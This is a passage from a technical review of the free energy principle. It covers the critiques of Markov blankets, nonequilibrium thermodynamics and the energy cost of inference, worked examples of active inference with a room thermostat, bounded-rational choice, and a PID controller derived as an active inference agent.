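Aguilera and colleagues call the range of suitable systems "very narrow", and counting the influences gives some idea of how narrow. With one variable of each kind, the general loop has eight independent influences. In the chain, two of these must be zero and the other six must form three equal pairs, which leaves three free choices. If the influences in a loop were chosen at random, the probability of meeting these requirements exactly would be zero.

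With one variable in each group, the chain has no circulation. With more variables, circulation can occur inside the agent or the environment, but not between them. Aguilera and colleagues consider this a serious limitation because living things depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings. These exchanges help keep the inside of an organism different from the outside and regulate the flow of energy and matter.

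The chain is also an odd picture of perception, because sensory states do not directly influence internal states and active states do not directly influence external states. Biehl and colleagues question whether such states should still be called "sensory" and "active". In their reply, Friston and colleagues suggest chains may be common where influences are short-range, as in a bacterium whose surface lies over the filaments that move it. They also propose a more general form, with circulation between external and sensory states and between internal and active ones. This restores the missing direct influences and leaves five of the eight free, which is still too few for a random loop to qualify. Aguilera and colleagues add that it is unclear how this form connects with free energy minimisation.

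Although exact blankets have probability zero, the theory could still apply approximately, as the geometry of a sphere does to a real ball. Proponents can answer that large systems with sparse connections have approximate blankets. Da Costa's sparse coupling conjecture, if proved, would support this answer and meet the objection about loops. But the heating example shows that it is not enough for the remaining correlation to be small. A thicker boundary would reduce it, but would also weaken the correlation between inside and outside that the theory interprets as inference. A useful theorem would have to show that the remaining correlation is small compared with the one interpreted as inference. Aguilera and colleagues expect strong or nonlinear couplings to worsen the problem in most cases, though they leave this to future work.

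### Beliefs that can be arbitrarily wrong

Even if both conditions hold, the 2013 argument requires a belief that depends only on the internal state, and a flow that descends the free energy of that belief. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems for which no such belief exists, and others for which it exists but its KL divergence from the true posterior can be arbitrarily large. In his original proof, Friston inferred from a zero gradient that the divergence was zero, but a zero gradient shows only that the divergence does not change as the internal and active states change.

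Friston, Da Costa and Parr answer that the size of the gap doesn't matter, because adding a constant to free energy leaves its slope, and so the system's motion, unchanged. This is correct about the motion but gives up much of what "inference" was supposed to mean. In the earlier example of three coupled variables, the external variable has a variance of 1/2 once the blanket variable is known. If each internal state encodes a belief whose mean is 5 units too high, the divergence is 25 nats for every value of the blanket variable, and the equations of motion are the same as for a perfect belief.

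The reply also concedes that the gap is not guaranteed to be constant. It restates the principle as the claim that one can always read self-organisation as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference". The alternative is to define the belief as equal to the posterior, which removes the gap but leaves the form of the belief unspecified.

In newer versions of the argument, the most likely internal state encodes the belief, rather than the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues accept that this is a different proposal, which their counterexamples do not refute. However, the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket, so they doubt that the internal states themselves encode anything. In the three-variable example, the blanket variable accounts for a third of the external variable's variance, while the actual internal variable accounts for only a ninth.

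### Why the average flow misleads

If a system passes all these tests, the derivation shows that its average flow at a given blanket state points towards lower free energy. According to Aguilera and colleagues, some papers then treated this average flow as the rate at which the most likely state changes, and even used the same symbol for both. The two differ because the blanket state is also changing.

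In the three-variable example, when the blanket variable b is 2, the most likely internal value is −1. Free energy is lowest there, so the average flow of the internal variable is zero. But b is falling at an average rate of 1, and the most likely internal value is −b/2, so that value is rising at a rate of 0.5. Free energy does not reflect this movement. Aguilera and colleagues find the same mismatch on the external side in the weakly coupled systems that meet the circulation requirement. To a first approximation, the average flow is zero while the most likely external state moves.

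When there is circulation, the average flow can even have the wrong sign. Aguilera and colleagues give an example with an external variable y and a blanket variable b:

- dy/dt = −y + 1.2b + noise
- db/dt = −y − b + noise

Apart from the noise, this system spirals in towards zero. When b is 1, the most likely value of y is about 0.05 and the average flow of y is about +1.15. The most likely value nevertheless falls towards zero at about 0.05 per unit of time, because b is falling. The average flow is correct across all the occasions on which b equals 1, but the system does not stay at b = 1, so using that average to predict how the most likely value changes would wrongly suggest that it moves away from zero.

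In simulations of six-variable systems with random couplings of ±0.1, a variable that followed the average flow drifted steadily away from the real one, because it ignored the random fluctuations and accumulated the error. The drift persisted even with the noise parameter reduced from 0.1 to 0.001 and an agent that only observed its environment without affecting it. To a first approximation, the two variables agree only if the agent is a pure observer and there is no noise.

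Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already said that the interpretation as inference "emerges only in expectation — or on average". Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that a population's actions maximise, on average, the number of genes it passes on. That could be true and still be of very little use for predicting what one animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's own history.

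Two comments on their paper defend the principle in different ways. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) discusses how the ambiguity arose in earlier papers, but argues that the critique misinterprets surprisal and free energy, especially their gradients and minima. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) considers the critics' derivations largely correct on two points but not fatal. It accepts that the state-based version is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that the path-based version restores the principle's explanatory power. This is a substantial retreat, because proponents use some of these simple systems as illustrations.

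### Statistical tools and physical boundaries

Even if a system satisfies every mathematical condition, its blanket may not be a real boundary. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ideas that are both called Markov blankets. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are a tool for working out which variables in a model matter to an inference. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be physical boundaries between agents and their environments.

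They illustrate the statistical idea with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. In this network, the blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge belongs there because, once the alarm has rung, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely, but it is not part of a physical boundary around the movement. The blanket also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller added a faulty battery as another cause of the alarm, the battery would join the blanket.

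Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the statistical idea of a blanket is uncontroversial but cannot settle where a mind or an organism ends. To treat the blanket as a boundary, proponents must add philosophical premises. Their claim about the boundary then depends on those premises, which need their own defence because the success of Bayesian networks in statistics is not evidence for them.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, consider the distinction too sharp and propose a continuum between instrumental and ontological readings. Another commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether the mind extends beyond the head. A continuum may well describe how scientists use Markov blankets, but conclusions about real boundaries still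 need to be justified.

### Organisms that change what they can be

The derivation starts with a fixed list of variables and a flow that does not change, but the variables that matter to an organism can change. When a tadpole turns into a frog, it begins to breathe air, so the pressure in its lungs starts to matter, and a list drawn up for the tadpole might not have included it. Aguilera and colleagues argue that an average over many trajectories hides an organism's history. They cite enactive theories of cognition, on which an organism makes sense of the world through its own past interactions.

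A proponent could describe the frog as an arrangement of molecules. The laws governing molecules don't change when a tadpole grows lungs, so the list could stay the same. But a frog replaces its molecules as it eats and breathes, and a blanket defined by particular molecules would soon be scattered around the pond. This reply therefore works only if the blanket can consist of different molecules at different times.

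### Paths and moving boundaries

The path-based version of the principle answers the objection about loops most directly, because it conditions on everything the boundary did over a period, including the earlier position of the heating switch and the moment when the squirrel buried its nut. Beck and Ramstead (2025) adopt this version in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* and acknowledge that systems whose inside and outside interact only through a boundary do not generally have a blanket in their steady distribution.

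Paths also keep the history that the average flow discards. However, the belief is still a function of the boundary, now through the boundary's path, so Biehl and colleagues' doubt about what the inside contributes remains. Using paths instead of states also does not make a statistical boundary physical.

Beck and Ramstead let the boundary move. They reject Friston's 2013 view that a flame has no Markov blanket. On a burning fuse, they place the boundary at the point where the temperature reaches ignition. This point travels along the fuse while the fuel stays in place, so the flame can persist as its material changes.

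Moving boundaries create a new problem, because there are far too many of them. Any stretch of fuse has a blanket, burning or not. Beck and Ramstead conclude that one has to "step outside of the logic" of the principle and add another criterion, parsimony. The best boundaries are those that give the simplest description of the whole system. Their algorithm looks for them as follows:

1. It assumes a few hidden variables for the environment, the boundary and the interior, with no direct influence between environment and interior.
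2. It labels each observed element by its current role. Labels can change over time, but an element cannot pass from the interior to the environment without first joining the boundary.
3. It alternates between improving the labels and improving its estimates of the hidden variables and their laws.
4. It repeats the whole process at least ten times and keeps the result with the lowest free energy, which favours simple descriptions.

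In a simulation of Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum to one another, an older method with fixed boundaries always picked out an object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object, even as the motion passed from one side to the other. The boundary then existed only briefly, during collisions. In another common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary between a moving object on one side and a moving environment on the other.

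On the burning fuse, the algorithm usually identified the flame as the object and dropped the label when the flame went out. Some runs chose the burned part of the fuse instead, but these had higher free energy. The flame's interior variable tracked heat release and correlated little with the flame's position, which the environment's variable tracked. In a simulated cell, the algorithm could use up to eleven objects and found five. It treated an early, disordered nucleus and a later, compact one as separate objects, although a biologist would probably call them stages of the same thing.

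These results answer the objection about changing matter and part of the objection about changing organisms, since elements can change roles and objects can appear and disappear. But the laws of motion and the number of available variables stay fixed during each run. Beck and Ramstead side with the statistical reading on whether the boundaries are real, saying that a good label helps with prediction and compression and need not have any "metaphysical significance". For example, they gave the algorithm the Lorenz attractor, in which a single point moves chaotically between two regions, and it labelled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other.

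The algorithm also builds a blanket into every model it fits, so finding one does not show that the system has one. To test whether a real cell has a blanket, researchers would have to check whether the fitted model predicts new recordings better than a model that allows direct influence between inside and outside.

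## What equilibrium means here, and the physical cost of inference

Even a cell with an exact Markov blanket would have to meet another condition of the steady-state argument, which is that the cell and its surroundings have settled down statistically. Writers often call this equilibrium, but the word has several meanings in this literature:

- At *thermodynamic equilibrium*, nothing flows on balance between any two parts of a system, and no energy is left that could do work.
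- In a *nonequilibrium steady state*, the statistics are also constant, but flows continue to circulate and a constant supply of energy keeps them going.
- At a *minimum of variational free energy*, an agent's beliefs fit its prior and its current observation as well as they can. This is a property of beliefs, and the next observation usually changes it.

The free-energy equilibria between several agents described earlier are a separate idea from game theory.

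### Coffee that is mixed but still turning

If someone stirs milk into coffee until the colour is even and then keeps stirring, the concentration of milk stays uniform while the liquid keeps turning. Suppose the cup is divided into three equal sectors, and each second a droplet of milk moves one sector clockwise with probability 0.6, one sector anticlockwise with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the droplet spends a third of its time in each sector, but it crosses every boundary clockwise three times as often as anticlockwise.

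A system obeys detailed balance if, for every pair of states, it moves from one to the other as often as it moves back. The stirred coffee breaks detailed balance. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a system moves irreversibly, so a film of it looks different when run backwards. Entropy production measures this difference. For the droplet, it is the KL divergence of the forward motion from the reversed motion, 0.4 ln 3, or about 0.44 nats per second. Once the liquid comes to rest, the droplet still wanders, but equally often in both directions, so entropy production is zero. The concentration is the same in both cases, so measuring it would not show whether the coffee was turning.

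Like the concentration, the steady distribution in the free energy principle can stay the same with or without circulation. The earlier example of three coupled variables has no circulation, so it obeys detailed balance, but its internal variable still encodes a belief about the external one. A system can therefore encode a belief in this sense while at equilibrium, so finding such an encoding in a cell would not show that the cell was alive.

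Researchers can estimate irreversibility from brain recordings. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues report that it is generally higher when people perform a task than when they rest, and lower during sleep and under anaesthesia. In molecular processes, irreversibility corresponds to heat given off, but they stress that in large-scale recordings it is only a statistical property of the signal and doesn't measure how much energy the brain uses.

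A coarse recording can also hide irreversibility. Someone who recorded only which half of the cup held the droplet would count as many crossings in one direction as in the other, because the droplet can't re-enter a half without first leaving it.

### Why a living agent cannot be at thermodynamic equilibrium

An organism is at equilibrium with its surroundings only when their temperatures are equal and every chemical difference has disappeared, including the differences in ion concentration across cell membranes. Kim (2023), in *Free energy and inference in living systems*, observes that organisms keep a body temperature different from that of their surroundings, and that the two become equal only when the organism ceases to exist. This is slightly too strong, since a person can be alive in a room at 36.5°C. Organisms maintain their temperature and chemical differences by taking in energy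 and giving off heat, so they reduce their own entropy only by increasing that of their environment. Non-living things can do this too. Millidge and colleagues give the example of convection cells, the rolling patterns in a fluid heated from below.

An agent that survives and "comes to equilibrium with its environment" must therefore have reached a nonequilibrium steady state or a minimum of variational free energy, and it can reach one without the other. Suppose the thermometer agent's heating keeps its room at 20°C while it is 5°C outside. The room is in a steady state because heat leaks out as fast as the heater supplies it. If the fuel runs out, the room cools to 5°C and reaches thermal equilibrium with the outdoors. The thermometer now reads "low", and the agent updates its belief to the posterior, which brings its free energy to the minimum for that reading, 1.347 nats. The agent from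 the cold store would reach 0.301 nats in the same unheated room. An agent at a minimum of free energy has beliefs that fit what it senses, but it may not be able to survive there.

### Joules and nats

Helmholtz free energy, the physicist's quantity, is A = U − TS, where U is a body's internal energy, T its temperature and S its entropy (earlier sections used S for surprisal). Variational free energy takes the same form if −ln p(o, s) is treated as the energy of the hidden state s and the temperature is set to 1:

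F = Σ q(s) [−ln p(o, s)] − H[q]

H[q] is the entropy of the agent's belief. After a "low" reading, the thermometer agent's model assigns an energy of 2.526 to a warm room and 1.715 to a cold one. The average energy under the posterior is 1.964, and subtracting the entropy of 0.617 gives an F of 1.347, as before.

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) explains why the forms match. One can derive both from Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy by fixing the average energy in physics and the average of −ln p(o, s) in statistics, so the shared form need not involve heat.

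The units differ too, since A is in joules and F is in nats. Multiplying by kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, converts nats to joules. At 300 K, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 1.347 nats becomes 5.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But this is generally not an energy anyone could measure in the agent. The figure would be the same for a chip and for a person with a notebook, and it would rise if the chip warmed up, even if its beliefs stayed the same.

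Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013), in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, distinguish the two quantities because one concerns what the brain represents and the other concerns its physical state. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, complains that Friston's early writings often conflated the two and confused many readers. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) is more careful, calling the thermodynamic formalism "a theoretical analogy to neuronal constraints".

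In a section labelled speculative, Kenny also works out when the two quantities would coincide. Neurons at thermal equilibrium would occupy low-energy states more often than high-energy ones, in fixed proportions. Holding the sensory neurons in one state moves the system away from this distribution and stores extra free energy, equal to kT times the KL divergence from equilibrium. If the equilibrium distribution is also the generative model, that divergence is the variational free energy.

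For example, one neuron could stand for the thermometer reading and another for the room, with equilibrium probabilities that match the thermometer agent's joint distribution. If the first neuron is held at "low" and the second settles, the pair stores 5.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules more free energy than at equilibrium, which it would give off as heat if the first neuron were released.

In this case, the conversion from nats to joules is physically correct. But the conversion requires detailed balance when no sensory neuron is held fixed, and Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues point out that realistic connections between neurons are asymmetric and produce nonequilibrium activity. Also, the "hidden state" in the equation is the second neuron, which represents the room only if training or evolution has made it do so.

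### Whether the two free energies share a minimum

Proponents also make a weaker claim, that the two free energies reach their minimum together. Sengupta and colleagues link them through a "complexity minimisation lemma". As *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* summarises it, thermodynamic free energy is lowest when complexity is lowest.

The argument starts from a hypothetical case in which sensory input stops. With no observations to explain, the accuracy term drops out of variational free energy, leaving only complexity, which falls to zero as beliefs return to the prior. An undisturbed body at constant temperature relaxes to thermal equilibrium, where its Helmholtz free energy is lowest. If the body encodes the prior at equilibrium, both free energies are lowest in that state.

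An organism, however, reaches the second minimum only when it dies. Someone asleep in a dark, silent room receives little sensory input, but their brain keeps using energy and stays far from equilibrium. A shared minimum also doesn't mean that the two quantities change together elsewhere. The thermometer agent's complexity is 0.566 nats when its belief in a warm room is 0.308 and zero when that belief is 0.8, but a chip could use the same power to store either belief.

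*Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* makes the more practical argument that a model with more parameters needs more neurons and therefore more energy. This is plausible, but it changes the meaning of "complexity" from the divergence between updated and prior beliefs to the size of the model. A large network that has not updated its beliefs has zero divergence but still needs energy.

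Another possible link is that accurate predictions help the brain avoid changes of state that use a lot of energy. Sengupta and colleagues estimate that signalling takes 20 to 60 per cent of the brain's energy, so the savings could be large. But this link depends on how neurons work and does not follow from the resemblance between the formulas.

A thermodynamic reading of the principle also assumes that a system's statistics have time to settle. Even a small sample of dilute hydrogen can take longer than the age of the universe to return close to an earlier state. An organism has far less time, and its possible states may change along the way, as the tadpole's do. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) argue that living things balance tendencies towards variation and uniformity, and that some disorganisation allows them to reorganise in ways nobody could have listed in advance. A stable state is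 also not always healthy, since a tumour can persist at the expense of the body around it.

### The price of a bit

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to handle information. Sengupta and colleagues illustrate this with gas in a box and a piston. If the box holds a single particle, using the piston to halve the particle's space lowers the entropy of its position by ln 2. This takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which leaves the box as heat. Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

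The bound applies to erasing information, so a computation that never discards any could in principle avoid it, but an agent with limited memory eventually has to overwrite old readings. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, say that some molecular switches, such as rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein in the eye, come close to the bound. Switches that run on ATP, the molecule that powers most processes in cells, are typically about ten times less efficient.

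### Memory that does not predict

Landauer's bound treats all erased bits alike, whether or not they were useful. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, show that usefulness matters too. They consider a system in contact with a heat bath and driven by a changing signal, such as a molecule responding to its chemical surroundings. At each step the signal changes, which does work on the system, and then the system responds. Its memory is the information its state carries about the current signal, and its predictive information is what the same state carries about the next signal. Still and colleagues prove that

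average energy dissipated as the signal changes = kT × (memory − predictive information)

They call the difference "nostalgia". Suppose a receptor has two states and, once settled, matches a two-valued signal 90 per cent of the time. This requires the wrong state to have 2.2 kT more energy than the right one. If the receptor settles fully at each step, the costs depend on how often the signal stays the same:

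| Chance that the signal stays the same | Memory (nats) | Predictive information (nats) | Nostalgia (nats) | Total energy dissipated per step (kT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.146 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.879 |

The receptor stores the same amount of information in every row of the table, but it dissipates more energy as the signal becomes less predictable. Nostalgia is only a lower bound on the total dissipation over a whole run, because the receptor also dissipates energy while it settles. Nostalgia accounts for 98 per cent of the total when the signal rarely changes and 42 per cent when the signal is random. *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) reports that the bound is tight when a system responds quickly and the signal drives it strongly.

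These amounts are tiny. Still and colleagues note that breaking down one ATP molecule releases about 500 millielectronvolts, roughly 20 kT, which is enough for more than a hundred steps in the row for 0.9.

Still and colleagues conclude that a system that keeps a memory and runs at maximum efficiency must be predictive. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) omits the memory requirement and claims that any sufficiently efficient system must encode a predictive representation of its environment. But a receptor that ignores the signal has no memory and no nostalgia, so it meets the bound perfectly while predicting nothing. Something else, such as natural selection, has to make memory worth having. Thermodynamics alone doesn't favour efficiency either. The 2020 paper also describes a theory on which driven matter tends, other things being equal, to end up in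 states with a history of reliably dissipating work.

Good prediction can also require more dissipation. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) models a sensor that tracks a regularly oscillating signal. A sensor that responds instantly carries the most information about the signal's present value, but the signal passes through the same value when rising and when falling. A slower sensor's state also reflects past values, which helps distinguish the two cases, and it can carry more information about the signal's value at some future times than about its present value. An agent that simply minimised its energy use might therefore lose useful predictions.

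Still and colleagues also assume that the system does not affect the signal. Their result applies to an agent that watches a thermometer but not to one that turns on the heating, so it supports only part of active inference. Their predictive information measures the actual statistical relation between system and signal, whereas variational free energy depends on the agent's model, which may be wrong.

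### An agent on a fixed energy budget

Fields and colleagues point out that most active inference models treat food as just another preferred observation, so they cannot represent an agent running out of energy for its own calculations. They divide the agent's boundary into one part that exchanges information and another that takes in fuel and gives off waste heat. The agent then has to balance its needs for new information, memory and fuel against the size of its boundary, because stronger interaction with the environment puts the boundary at risk.

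Fields and colleagues expect this trade-off to produce different ways of life. A plant in a stable climate has a predictable energy supply and can remain passive, while a carnivore has to take more risks because its food is rare and hard to get. An animal that recognises many different objects also needs a large brain and the energy to run it. Fields and colleagues derive these predictions from a general framework and do not test them against measurements of plants or animals.

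When energy is scarce, an agent may have to use its senses and other processes one at a time. Fields and colleagues argue that only a system made of several parts can control this switching, with one part distributing energy to the others. To prevent competition, that part must be the others' only source of energy and must get all its information about the outside world from them. It can learn how its allocations affect the future energy supply. On this account, attention favours whatever maintains that supply, and curiosity has to bring in at least as much energy as it uses. Fields and colleagues acknowledge an exception in species that put all their resources into reproducing once and then die.

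They also say that the need for energy solves the "dark room" problem, the worry that an agent minimising uncertainty would stay in a dark room where nothing surprising happens. An agent that stays there will starve. But the need for energy explains only why such agents die out. An individual agent will leave only if hunger is something to avoid under its preferences or its model.

*Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, a post on agent foundations, likewise complains that standard models of agents describe information passing in and out but leave out energy. It gives the example of a video of tumbling cubes, where most of the information may concern scratches and lighting, even though these involve little of the energy and matter less to how the cubes move. A commenter replied that what matters is usable energy, since the oceans contain a great deal of energy that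 nobody can exploit. The post's author answered that usable energy is easy to get for people with a power outlet and food at hand. An energy budget therefore shapes an agent's choices only when usable energy is scarce.

When energy is scarce, the receptor example suggests that an agent does better to track two equally important, unrelated signals roughly than to track one closely. Suppose each signal stays the same 90 per cent of the time. Raising a receptor's accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent increases its predictive information from 0.222 to 0.351 nats, but increases its energy use from 0.176 to 0.450 kT per step. Two 90 per cent receptors, one on each signal, would use only 0.352 kT per step and provide 0.444 nats in total.

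Acting on the world could also reduce the energy needed for memory by making the signal steadier. If heating a room raised the chance of an unchanged reading from 0.9 to 0.99, the receptor would dissipate about 7 × 10⁻²² joules less per step, ignoring the feedback that Still and colleagues exclude. If each step lasts a second, a one-kilowatt heater uses 1,000 joules per step. Even a trillion receptors would save less than a billionth of a joule per step, so this saving could not be the reason for heating the room.

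## Changing the model or changing the world

Heating a room and revising a belief about it both lower free energy, so either can replace the other. An agent whose model adapts easily to a cold room therefore has little reason to warm it.

### A room at 16 degrees

Suppose an agent expects its room to be at 20°C and its thermometer reads 16. Write s for the reading, m for the agent's estimate of the temperature, v_s for the variance of the thermometer's errors and v_p for the variance of the agent's prior. With normal distributions, and leaving out a constant, free energy is

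F = (s − m)² / (2v_s) + (m − 20)² / (2v_p)

Perception changes m. F is lowest when m is an average of the reading and 20, weighted by their precisions (the inverses of their variances). Action changes s. The push to act is the rate at which F falls as the reading rises, (m − s) / v_s. Once perception has settled on the best m, the push is

(20 − s) / (v_s + v_p)

With v_s = 1, three agents that differ only in their prior variance respond like this:

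| Prior variance | Estimate | F before perception | F after perception | Push to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19.2 | 8 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 16.04 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Perception removes a fifth of the free energy when the prior variance is 0.25 and four fifths when it is 4, leaving the rest for action. As the variance grows without limit, the push to act falls to zero. This trade-off follows from the equations for one reading and one hidden cause, and is not a general theorem about agents.

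Here the model's flexibility, rather than its knowledge, takes the place of action. If the room is at 16°C, the flexible agent has the more accurate belief and does less about the cold. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) reports the same kind of compromise in a simulated agent on a temperature gradient. When the agent's desired temperature conflicted with the one it sensed, its estimate settled between the two.

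The constant in F includes a penalty for flexibility, because a model that spreads its probability over many readings gives each of them less. In a room at 20°C, the surprisal of the reading is 1.03 nats for the agent with a prior variance of 0.25 and 1.72 nats for the agent with a prior variance of 4. This penalty is the same at every temperature, so it gives the flexible agent no reason to turn on the heating.

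Learning weakens the push further. If the room stayed at 16°C and the agent could adjust its prior variance, surprisal would be lowest at a variance of 15, where the push is only 0.25. If it could also adjust its expectation of 20°C, it would come to expect 16°C and stop trying to warm the room. Something has to keep the agent from learning this. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of people and AIs, describes the usual solution in an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Evolution gives an animal "fixed priors" about variables such as body temperature, and these do not update however long the animal stays cold.

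Flexibility weakens the push to act, which can delay or reduce action without preventing it, depending on the heater. If heating power rises at a rate equal to the push, the room reaches 20°C in either case, but takes four times as long with a prior variance of 4 as with 0.25. If heating power equals the push, and each unit of power raises the room's temperature by one degree from 16°C, the room settles at 17.8°C for the less flexible agent and 16.7°C for the more flexible one.

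### Turning down the senses

Active inference explains movement in the same way. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a rising arm, and reflexes contract the muscles until those sensations arrive. But at first, sensory signals indicate that the arm is still. If the brain relied on these signals, it would revise its prediction, and the reflexes would not raise the arm. According to the theory, the brain temporarily reduces the precision it assigns to these signals, so that the prediction lasts long enough to cause the movement. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, use low sensory precision for this purpose in an artificial controller.

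In the temperature equations, raising v_s from 1 to 10 for the agent with a prior variance of 4 moves the estimate from 16.8 to 18.9, as the account of movement requires. But the push to act falls from 0.8 to 0.29, because v_s also sets how much weight action gives to the remaining mismatch. Giving the senses less weight therefore encourages action only if it affects perception more than the reflexes. If perception uses a variance of 10 while the reflexes still use 1, the push rises to 2.9.

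Kulveit says the difference between perceiving and acting lies at the edge of the body. Suppose the brain predicts that a muscle will be contracted to 0.75, but it is contracted to 0.6. If the muscle can't contract further, it works as a sense organ, and the brain has to revise its prediction. If it can, it contracts and removes the error. Kulveit tells Filan that much of the machinery behind the muscle could be the same in both cases. That seems plausible for a reflex, but the numbers above show that the machinery must still control how much perception and action each respond to the same error.

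### Choosing with limited capacity

The agents so far find their best estimate at no cost. Real ones have limited time and memory, and an antelope that compared every escape route before running would be eaten. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, represent such limits by giving the agent a default p0, which is how it would choose without deliberating. The agent then picks the probabilities p that maximise

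E[U] − (1/β) KL(p || p0)

U is utility, and 1/β is the penalty, in units of utility, for each nat by which the agent departs from its default p0. The agent does best by choosing each option x with probability proportional to p0(x) exp(βU(x)).

Suppose an agent leaves the heating off nine times in ten out of habit, and that turning it on has a utility of 1 and leaving it off a utility of 0:

| β | Chance of turning the heating on | Expected utility | Processing cost | Utility minus cost |
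|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.392 | 0.551 |

When β is 0.5, the agent mostly keeps to its habit, because choosing the better option with certainty would carry a penalty of 4.6 units of utility, far more than the option is worth. When β is 5, the agent usually turns the heating on, and the probability that it does so approaches 1 as β grows further. The last column gives the choice's certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed utility the agent would accept in place of the choice.

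Ortega and Braun derive the form of the cost by assuming that the cost of settling on an option depends only on its probability, that less probable options have a higher cost, and that splitting a decision into stages doesn't change the total. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. For example, the cost of narrowing eight equally likely options down to one is ln 8, whether the agent does it at once or by halving the options three times.

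Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, point out that the formula measures the resources used in deliberation only by where deliberation starts and ends, so a single β can't show how to balance time against memory or power. Finding the best trade-off would also take resources, and may be harder than the original problem, which leads to a regress. They suggest treating the formula as a description of agents that act as if they were making the trade-off, without needing to calculate it.

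The same formula covers perception if the utility of a hypothesis is the log probability of the observation under that hypothesis. Expected utility is then accuracy, the KL term is complexity, and β = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. After a "low" reading, the original thermometer agent lowers its probability of a warm room from 0.8 to 0.308 with β = 1, but only to 0.571 with β = 0.5.

Limited processing can therefore increase the push to act. In the room at 16°C, perception with β = 0.1 is equivalent to multiplying v_s by ten, so the agent with a prior variance of 4 again estimates 18.9 and has a push of 2.9, provided its reflexes still use the original v_s. This leads to more action only when selecting an action takes little processing. If the choice requires deliberation, and the agent has little capacity for that too, it will keep to its habit of leaving the heating off.

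### The free energy of choice and the free energy of inference

Ortega and Braun maximise a quantity that is also called free energy, with its sign reversed. Gottwald and Braun call it free energy from constraints and argue that it differs in purpose from the variational free energy of active inference. It describes a trade-off between something the agent wants and a limit on how far the agent can depart from its default, and β expresses how tight that limit is.

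Minimising variational free energy rescales a reference function, such as the thermometer agent's joint probabilities for a "low" reading, so that its values add up to one. This need not involve any limit on resources.

One can convert either into the other. In the heating example with β = 0.5, the reference function is 0.9 for "off" and 0.1 × exp(0.5), or 0.165, for "on". Dividing each by their sum gives 0.845 and 0.155, the same probabilities as before, and a program that minimised variational free energy would reach them too. But this match would not explain why the agent has that default or why departing from it is penalised. An agent can also fall short in variational inference for a different reason. For example, if it can represent only normal distributions and the true posterior has two peaks, changing β would not let it represent both.

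Gottwald and Braun also doubt that perception and planning in active inference minimise a single free energy. The reference function has to contain both the agent's preferences and its model of the world, and the theory doesn't determine how to combine them. In the most common version, expected free energy sets the probability of each action in the reference function. Like the epistemic priors described earlier, expected free energy depends on beliefs that the agent is still working out, so the reference function changes as those beliefs change. Researchers usually avoid this by optimising beliefs about states separately for each action and then optimising the actions. Gottwald and Braun conclude that, in practice, perception and action then minimise different quantities.

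In another version, the agent multiplies its model by its preferences. This restores a single free energy, but it also makes the version a case of control as inference, an existing machine learning method that infers which actions would probably lead to success. The agent in the cold room avoids the difficulty because it responds to its current reading and does not plan.

### A controller that is wrong about its world

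An agent with little flexibility can regulate its surroundings well even when its beliefs are badly wrong. Baltieri and Buckley show this with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard engineering method. A PID controller adds three responses to the gap between a target and a reading, based on the gap's present size, its accumulated total over time and how fast it is changing.

Their derivation builds an active inference agent that does the same:

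1. The agent's model contains one hidden variable, whose value, rate of change and acceleration it senses with some noise.
2. The agent believes that this variable returns to its target almost instantly. Its best estimate is then the target itself, whatever it senses.
3. The agent assumes that one unit of action raises the reading, its rate of change and its acceleration by one unit each.
4. The agent changes its action in whatever direction lowers free energy.

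For a constant target r and a reading y, with y′ and y″ for its rate of change and acceleration, the last step gives

da/dt = π₀(r − y) − π₁y′ − π₂y″

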